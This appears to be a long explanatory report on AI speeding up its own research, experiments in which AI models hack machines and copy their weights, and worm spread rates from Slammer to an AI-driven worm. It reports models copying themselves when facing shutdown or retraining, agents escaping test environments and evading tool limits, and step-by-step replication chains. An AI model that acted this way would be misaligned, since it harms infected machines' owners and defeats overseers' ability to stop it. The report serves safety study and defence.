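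| 5 | 32× | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

With the floor on doubling time, growth after year 3.75 is only exponential: speed rises by a factor of 16 every year and no longer becomes infinite at year 4. Someone watching in year 3.7 couldn't have told the two cases apart, because the doublings had been getting shorter in both.

Growth that is only exponential can still be dangerously fast. The doublings now come eight times as often as they did at the start, so each year contains eight years of progress at the original pace. AI software starts from a faster pace than that, because its efficiency triples every year, doubling about every seven and a half months. At eight times that pace, it would double roughly every four weeks. Ord makes the same point with a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of ordinary progress into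 each year without changing the shape of the curve. Safety research and public institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in ability.

The minimum time an improvement takes depends on its kind. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months to design a better way of training a model, and seconds to rewrite the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools. An AI could rewrite its scaffold millions of times, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same. He thinks growth will most plausibly accelerate as machines take over from people, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

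Ord's result counts against the most extreme version of foom, a takeoff in hours, which would require the important rounds to take minutes or each round to bring an enormous gain. The result counts much less strongly against a takeoff in months, which needs only a few short rounds with large gains.

His paper also gives reasons for care about measurement. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would look like the start of an explosion, but there would still be no vertical asymptote if the pattern continued. The choice of scale matters too. Chess programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Papers often describe this progress as only linear, which sounds like evidence of diminishing returns, because they use the Elo rating, which is logarithmic.

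### How strong the loop is now

In Eth and Davidson's model, AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues study the period before that by multiplying three numbers: how much research effort increases when models become more capable, how much more capable models become when software gets more efficient, and r. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when staff and compute stay the same.

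The measure of capability is an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into a single score. With r at 1, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of the 15% required.

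Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Research effort also rises by less than the engineers' productivity, because research needs compute as well as labour. But the result depends heavily on r. If software efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. The benefit per point is probably rising too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

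The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much bigger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also says he could be wrong and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

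Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all his co-authors belong. Their own rough figures leave a gap of less than two. In their formula, Naam's gap of five to ten would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, which is quite possible. Technical workers in an early 2026 METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 study found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive. Naam's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the average over that period, but a less convincing description of the newest models.

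A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress greatly. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Burtsev describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, while below 1 the gains shrink each round but still add up. If the number is 0.5, each improvement leads to half as much again, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total is twice the original gain. At 0.9, the total is ten times the original gain, a speedup that matches Ord's decade of progress in a year without an explosion.

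### What the companies' figures show

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). This was one of three futures Anthropic described. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic thought another was more likely, in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of the research. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems.

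Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that both companies have published. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Neither number measures progress. More code is not necessarily better, and OpenAI's figure measures compute used, not what it achieved, and could have started near zero. The increase does suggest that OpenAI found coding AI useful enough to justify the compute.

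A test of research judgement is more informative, because judgement is what sceptics most often say AI lacks. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and in April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time.

The best evidence so far comes from METR, an outside organization whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the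 Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

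According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

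Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want to look fast.

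In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. It was less cautious in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

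METR's estimate is the best reply to Naam, who had written six weeks earlier that there were no signs of acceleration, but it covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could accelerate in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, such as coding and mathematics, while progress in other kinds of work stayed slow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work, because it lacks basic learning abilities. A narrow acceleration might still spread if AI researchers used it to find algorithms that learn as efficiently as people do.

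The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion matters as much as people in AI think. Introducing Naam's essay, Smith wrote that AI would look godlike by 2040 with or without one, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he questions whether the AI safety debate should revolve around it. He may be right about where AI ends up, but detecting a dangerous system and responding to it is a very different problem if AI gets there in six months rather than fourteen years.

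How soon it could happen depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a loop with a reproduction number of 0.5 would also eventually double the pace, and would then accelerate no further unless it became stronger. One measurement of the speed-up isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. Companies could make this easier by publishing the figures Cunningham and colleagues ask for: how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

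## Experiments in which AI models copy themselves to other computers

An AI spreading over the internet would have to copy itself onto other people's computers, whereas a company can run copies of its AI on its own chips. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how much of this task current models can do. The models have improved quickly, but the tests are much easier than the real task.

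### Testing the steps separately

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published a set of replication tests called *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. *RepliBench* divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computers, getting hold of the model's weights, deploying a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The team wrote 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, and tried them on five leading models.

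The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when counting only the hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts scores about 50%. This measure is reasonable for steps an AI could quietly retry, but too generous for steps where a failed attempt would alert someone.

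The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and take weights from storage with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up copies that kept running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 each succeeded more than 60% of the time. The newer models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at deploying copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row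 without anyone noticing.

As with the scenario's four links, the chances multiply, so an AI with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. A test of the whole process is therefore more informative than separate tests of each step, even if it makes some steps easier.

### Copying to a machine the AI can already use

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai connected 32 language models to software that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself, but not how. The target was a simulated second machine that the system could already access, with only basic software installed. The system had to transfer its weights and the surrounding program, install whatever was missing, and start a copy that responded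 to requests and could keep working without the original.

Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 showed that they could copy themselves. Larger models generally did better. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. A 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer.

Pan and colleagues contrasted their results with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests of their own models, which had found little risk of replication. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pan and colleagues defined self-replication as copying to a device the AI "has access to", so their systems never had to pay for a computer or break into one. The study is still important because it showed that a model doesn't have to be among the best to copy itself. Even the strongest of the 32 systems ranked well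 below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards.

The software around a model also affects the result. Pan and colleagues wrote a general-purpose program that made each model review what it had learned and plan three steps ahead. A model may fail a replication test because its software was poor, so a low score is weak evidence that it could never succeed.

### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published an experiment in which an AI broke into a computer and copied itself there in a single run, which had not happened in either of the other two studies. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) placed an AI agent on one simulated machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. They told the agent in a single prompt to break into the second machine and set up a working copy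 of itself there, including the weights and the software that lets the model act, and gave it no further help.

Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, transferring them, starting the software that runs them, and getting the copy to answer a request. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered.

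Researchers tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which copied their own weights. They also tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights are not publicly available, so they had to install a Qwen model instead, as Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*.

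| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
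| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting those runs as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of ability, especially for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

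The samples are also fairly small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so its true rate may differ from Qwen3.6-27B's even though the two tied. The jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too big to be due to chance.

That jump came mostly from the Claude models getting much better, over nine months, at installing and running a large AI model, which is ordinary technical work rather than hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the model's files in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse, transferred the files in all 35, and got a working copy in 29. The planted weaknesses were too easy, even for Opus 4, to show whether the models had also become better at breaking in.

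Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, but each copy it made was a Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time when it had to make the next copy. The 81% is therefore not the rate at which Opus 4.6 could spread. To spread as itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems, which the experiment did not test.

### A chain of copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies, first on simulated machines. They saved the state of a machine on which an agent had set up a copy, then used that copy to attack a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third.

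Air and colleagues then tried it on four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt and did not intervene again. It broke into the American machine, transferred its weights and instructions, and started a copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. They then stopped it, although the last copy was still working and could have attacked another target.

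The chain proves that this is possible, but it is little evidence of how reliably it would work. At a success rate of 33%, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. But an AI on the internet could try again after a failure or move on to another target. A low success rate would slow it down but not necessarily stop it, as long as it made new copies faster than people removed the old ones. In a longer experiment, CleverHans, a research group at the University of Toronto, let an AI-driven worm spread on a test network for seven days.

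### How far the tests are from the real internet

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy. Each had a single planted weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, such as firewalls and intrusion detection. The login details for the whole machine were also in places where real applications rarely keep them.

The agent didn't have to look for a target, because the prompt named one. In the chain across four machines, the researchers had arranged for the same name to lead to the next machine each time. On the internet, an AI would have to find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside experiments.

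Few machines could run a copy of these models. Qwen3.5-122B needs room for 119 gigabytes of weights and two H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips made by Nvidia. The two smaller models that succeeded need only one older data-centre chip, but most servers on the internet don't have even that. File size is less of a barrier, since a gigabit connection can transfer 119 gigabytes in about 16 minutes.

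Several outside experts thought the experiment looked more alarming than it was. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly considered the research valuable but expected much less impressive results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence argues that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware to replicate feasibly. He is more worried about criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, calls the system "a worm with a planner attached", but thinks the rate of improvement is new.

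The experts quoted by Live Science also say that moving such large files across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues are less confident that anyone would notice. Businesses that run AI move large models all the time, and the agents in the experiment varied how they transferred and installed the files. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. A transfer of 119 gigabytes would stand out in many offices, but much less at an AI company, which is also more likely to have the chips the AI needs. The ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, though, and a company may notice sooner if an intruder is using expensive chips that it needs.

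Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who co-wrote the study, told *The Guardian* that the world was "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, which could steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment supports part of this by showing that an open-weight model can copy itself from one vulnerable machine to the next. But it didn't test stealing the weights of a closed model or finding thousands of suitable machines, which are two of the hardest parts.

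### Smaller models on cheaper machines

The shortage of suitable machines would matter less if a model could run on household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic estimate that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across gadgets such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes.

Researchers first tested whether small models could run on everyday devices. One model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of device they tried. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another test, in which researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly.

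Zhou and Freeman tested whether an AI worm could spread by releasing it on one of eight simulated devices. Its task was to find the other devices, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four out of five trials. The small models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. When they could leave notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

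The experiments showed that a small model can run on cheap devices and that a larger one can do the copying, but no single model did both. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. This extrapolation is reasonable, but it is about performance in a simplified test. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

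Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to support its headline. As Nolan reports, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. Because no password was needed, the test provides almost no evidence about whether the programs could break into a secured machine, although many cheap devices are insecure. The objection about launching the programs weakens the result more, because a worm in the wild would have to start its own copies. The instruction to spread is a problem only if the result is taken as evidence of what an AI would do unprompted.

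Anthropic expects the number of devices infected by a worm that carries an AI model to double every few days, and thinks the worm would be hard to get rid of because it could not be switched off from one central place. Even if this forecast is right, the copies would be small models on slow hardware, so the worm could be a serious nuisance, or worse, without bringing a takeoff any closer.

### Whether a model would try

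Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a model can replicate if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. In the main tests, people told the models to replicate, so the success rates measure only capability.

A few experiments have tested whether models are inclined to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues gave some of their systems an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down. In some trials, the system copied itself to another machine without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and controlled a group of computers. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its own weights in 35–80% of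 trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

AISI, by contrast, had seen no evidence by December 2025 of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This is compatible with the other experiments, because in each of them the researchers had created a situation that gave the model a reason to copy itself. Those experiments show that a model can copy itself without a direct order, but they don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

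Air and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies train AI to pursue long-term goals. An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running, so training could reward self-preservation without anyone intending it. This is plausible, but there were no known spontaneous attempts while AISI's measure of capability rose from 5% to 60%.

A model's own inclination to copy itself matters much less if a person tells it to. Somebody could remove an open-weight model's refusals and instruct it to spread, and might then be unable to stop it. In the near future, this is a more plausible route to rogue AI than a model deciding by itself to escape. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer treat the ability to replicate as enough on its own to require stricter safeguards.

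### Evidence from outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of an AI model copying itself onto other people's computers outside an experiment, though models have done something related in several cases.

Live Science describes a December 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining cryptocurrency is a way to obtain money, which is the first of the four parts of replication in *RepliBench*, but Live Science doesn't report that the agent copied itself.

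In other cases, AI models have broken into outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

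Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found nothing else of similar or greater severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

These incidents partly answer O'Reilly's objection, since the models got into real systems that nobody had weakened for a test. They are weaker evidence about propensity, because people had set the models hacking exercises, apparently against simulated targets, and unauthorised access is only one step towards replication.

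The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) are milder. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

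The October report shows that a model will sometimes go past a limit on a real website while doing a task. That propensity is worrying, but none of the report's four categories involves a model copying itself or trying to survive. The report covers only Anthropic's own tests and internal use, so it can't rule out replication elsewhere.

The lack of known cases outside experiments is only modest reassurance, because the models that have copied their own weights in experiments are open-weight. People can run them on their own machines without any AI company keeping a record. If one of these models started spreading, the first person to notice would probably be the owner of an infected computer.

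## How fast worms spread: Slammer in 2003 and an AI-driven worm in 2026

If an AI began copying itself across the internet, people could stop it only by removing copies faster than it made new ones. Ordinary computer worms are the best evidence on how that might go, because researchers have watched several spread across the internet.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, months after Microsoft had released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak using traffic records from several networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. Moore and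 colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher.

Slammer spread so fast mainly because it was small. The whole worm fit in a single 404-byte packet, which was enough to infect a machine. Each infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each target to reply, and the number of machines it had infected took about 37 minutes to double. It still infected over 359,000 machines in a day, probably more than Slammer did.

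Slammer only used the computers it infected to spread, but the traffic alone led to cancelled flights and broken cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later account by Moore and colleagues, adds that data-entry terminals for the emergency services in Bellevue, Washington, also failed.

Slammer's spread slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for bandwidth, and it ended because hardly any vulnerable machines were left. Network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick, and Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that little important traffic needed. The blocks relieved the congestion but came too late to stop the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

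Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could limit a worm this fast. They added that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### The growth equation

The year before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, showed that a simple equation fitted the spread of Code Red well. It is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics:

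da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, t is the time in hours, and da/dt is how fast that share is growing. K is the number of machines each copy infects per hour at the start, when nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected. The factor 1 − a is the share still uninfected. As it shrinks, more of the worm's attempts hit machines that already have it.

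At the start, 1 − a is almost 1, so growth is exponential, and the number of copies doubles about every 0.69/K hours. Once half the machines have the worm, each copy infects new ones at half its original rate. Growth then slows towards zero as the worm runs out of targets.

K depends on the total number of vulnerable machines, because a worm that picks addresses at random finds targets more often when there are more of them. Early in the outbreak, each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses per second out of roughly 4.3 billion. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among them, a copy would find one about every 14 seconds. The number of copies would then double about every ten seconds, close to the 8.5 seconds that Moore and colleagues estimated.

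K falls when owners patch their servers. Staniford and colleagues put Code Red's K at about 1.8 on 19 July 2001, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, shorter than the 37 that Moore and colleagues report. The worm's code made it stop spreading at midnight. It started again on 1 August but spread more slowly, with a K of only about 0.7, apparently because owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in between.

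In this equation, an infected machine stays infected. If people clean up machines at a rate of R per hour, the growth rate becomes K × a × (1 − a) − R × a. The worm dies out when R is larger than K, meaning that the average copy survives for less than 1/K hours. For Slammer, 1/K was about 12 seconds.

### Faster worms and quieter ones

Staniford and colleagues also simulated how fast a carefully planned worm could spread among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that tried addresses ten times as fast as one resembling Code Red infected nearly all of them in under an hour. When it also started with a list of 10,000 likely targets, and its copies avoided repeating each other's work, the time fell to about 15 minutes. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. A few months later, Slammer infected most of its targets within ten minutes without a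 starting list.

They argued that a worm with a complete list of targets could infect three million web servers in under thirty seconds. This estimate depends on the worm being tiny. They assumed it would be about five kilobytes, so that even a slow home connection of the time could send ten copies in three seconds. The same connection would need about 86 days to send one copy of a 119-gigabyte AI model, so the thirty-second estimate is of little use for predicting how fast such a model could spread.

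The slow worm that Staniford and colleagues described is more relevant to AI. It would wait for ordinary contact between machines, such as a file-sharing program connecting to another user, and pass itself along with the normal traffic. Because it would make almost no unusual connections, they thought it could take over ten million machines before anyone noticed. A slow spread helps defenders only if they detect the worm early.

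### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment with a worm that works out its own attacks. The team connected an open-weight language model from 2025 to software that let it examine other computers, plan attacks and copy the worm. They did not retrain the model, which can run on a single data-centre chip. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and let it run for seven days without intervening.

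On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, mostly because the model chose the right attack but made mistakes carrying it out. But the copies kept retrying difficult machines, and often one eventually got in.

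Most of the machines had no chip that could run the model, so the worm's copies on them were small programs that sent requests to a model running elsewhere. In the 15 main runs, even the machines meant to have suitable chips relied on a shared pool of 30 chips that the researchers had set up. The researchers tested installation of the model separately by giving the worm full access to machines with suitable chips. It set up a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

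The 20.4 copies are therefore weaker evidence of self-replication than Palisade's copies, each of which ran its own model. But the experiment shows that an AI-driven worm can use machines that are far too weak to run the AI. The worm would still need some capable machines, and if it lost all of them, the remaining copies couldn't plan.

Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. These changes were repairs and did not make the underlying model more capable. But a worm that rewrites its code might disable an off switch placed there, so Guan and colleagues put their containment outside the virtual machines.

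### Why one patch is not enough

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it uses will stop it from spreading, but owners often don't install the patches in time. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched months before. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that an accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours. GovAI estimates that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, another worm from 2017, could have caused around $100 billion in damage, so a worm can be a disaster even without a takeoff.

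WannaCry and NotPetya both used attack tools that the US National Security Agency developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked. GovAI takes this as a sign that the shortage of such tools limited attacks like these fairly tightly. AI could ease that shortage by doing some of the work that used to take expert attackers.

The Toronto worm examined each machine for weaknesses, such as outdated software, a careless setting or a password reused from elsewhere, and chose its attacks to match, rather than using a fixed set. If one approach failed, it could try another. Patching a single flaw closes only one way into some machines.

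The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues gave three machines weaknesses made public in April and May 2026 and let the worm look up published information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could attack machines in the days or weeks between the announcement of a flaw and when most owners have installed the patch.

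Patching everything quickly still helps, because a machine with fewer weaknesses takes more attempts to break into, which lowers K. Organisations can also use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. In the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, recommends software updates, strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Following all of this familiar advice matters more against a worm that can look for any weakness.

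Dividing a network into parts would probably help most against a worm that has already got in. In the Toronto experiment, every machine could reach every other one, and Guan and colleagues say that even basic barriers between parts of the network would have limited the worm substantially. Such barriers work whichever flaw the worm has found, because it has to contact a machine to attack it.

The worm left recognisable traces as it moved between machines, so monitoring could also catch it. It left these traces partly because the researchers chose not to give it any way to hide. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, calls it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* and wants researchers to develop countermeasures as fast as possible.

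### How long defenders would have

The larger of the two models that Palisade tested in chains of copies takes up 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times as much as Slammer's packet. Sending a file that size takes only minutes on a fast connection, so it may not be the slowest step. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a small network, and most of that time was spent running the model, because each target required hundreds of calls to it.

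A worm that starts with one copy and keeps doubling reaches 100,000 copies after just under 17 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at four different speeds. The last column uses the equation with cleaning added, and gives the longest copies could survive on average if the worm is to stop growing.

| Worm | Time per doubling | Time to 100,000 copies | Copy lifetime at which growth stops |
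|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 hours | 53 minutes |
| Palisade's chain of copies | 54 minutes | 15 hours | 78 minutes |
| Toronto worm | 38 hours | 26 days | 55 hours |

The Palisade figure is the average time per copy in the chain across four rented machines. To reach 100,000 copies in 15 hours, every attempt would have to succeed, and every copy would have to keep making new ones without running out of vulnerable machines with the right chips. If each attempt took 54 minutes but only a third succeeded, as with that model in Palisade's main test, reaching 100,000 would take about 36 hours.

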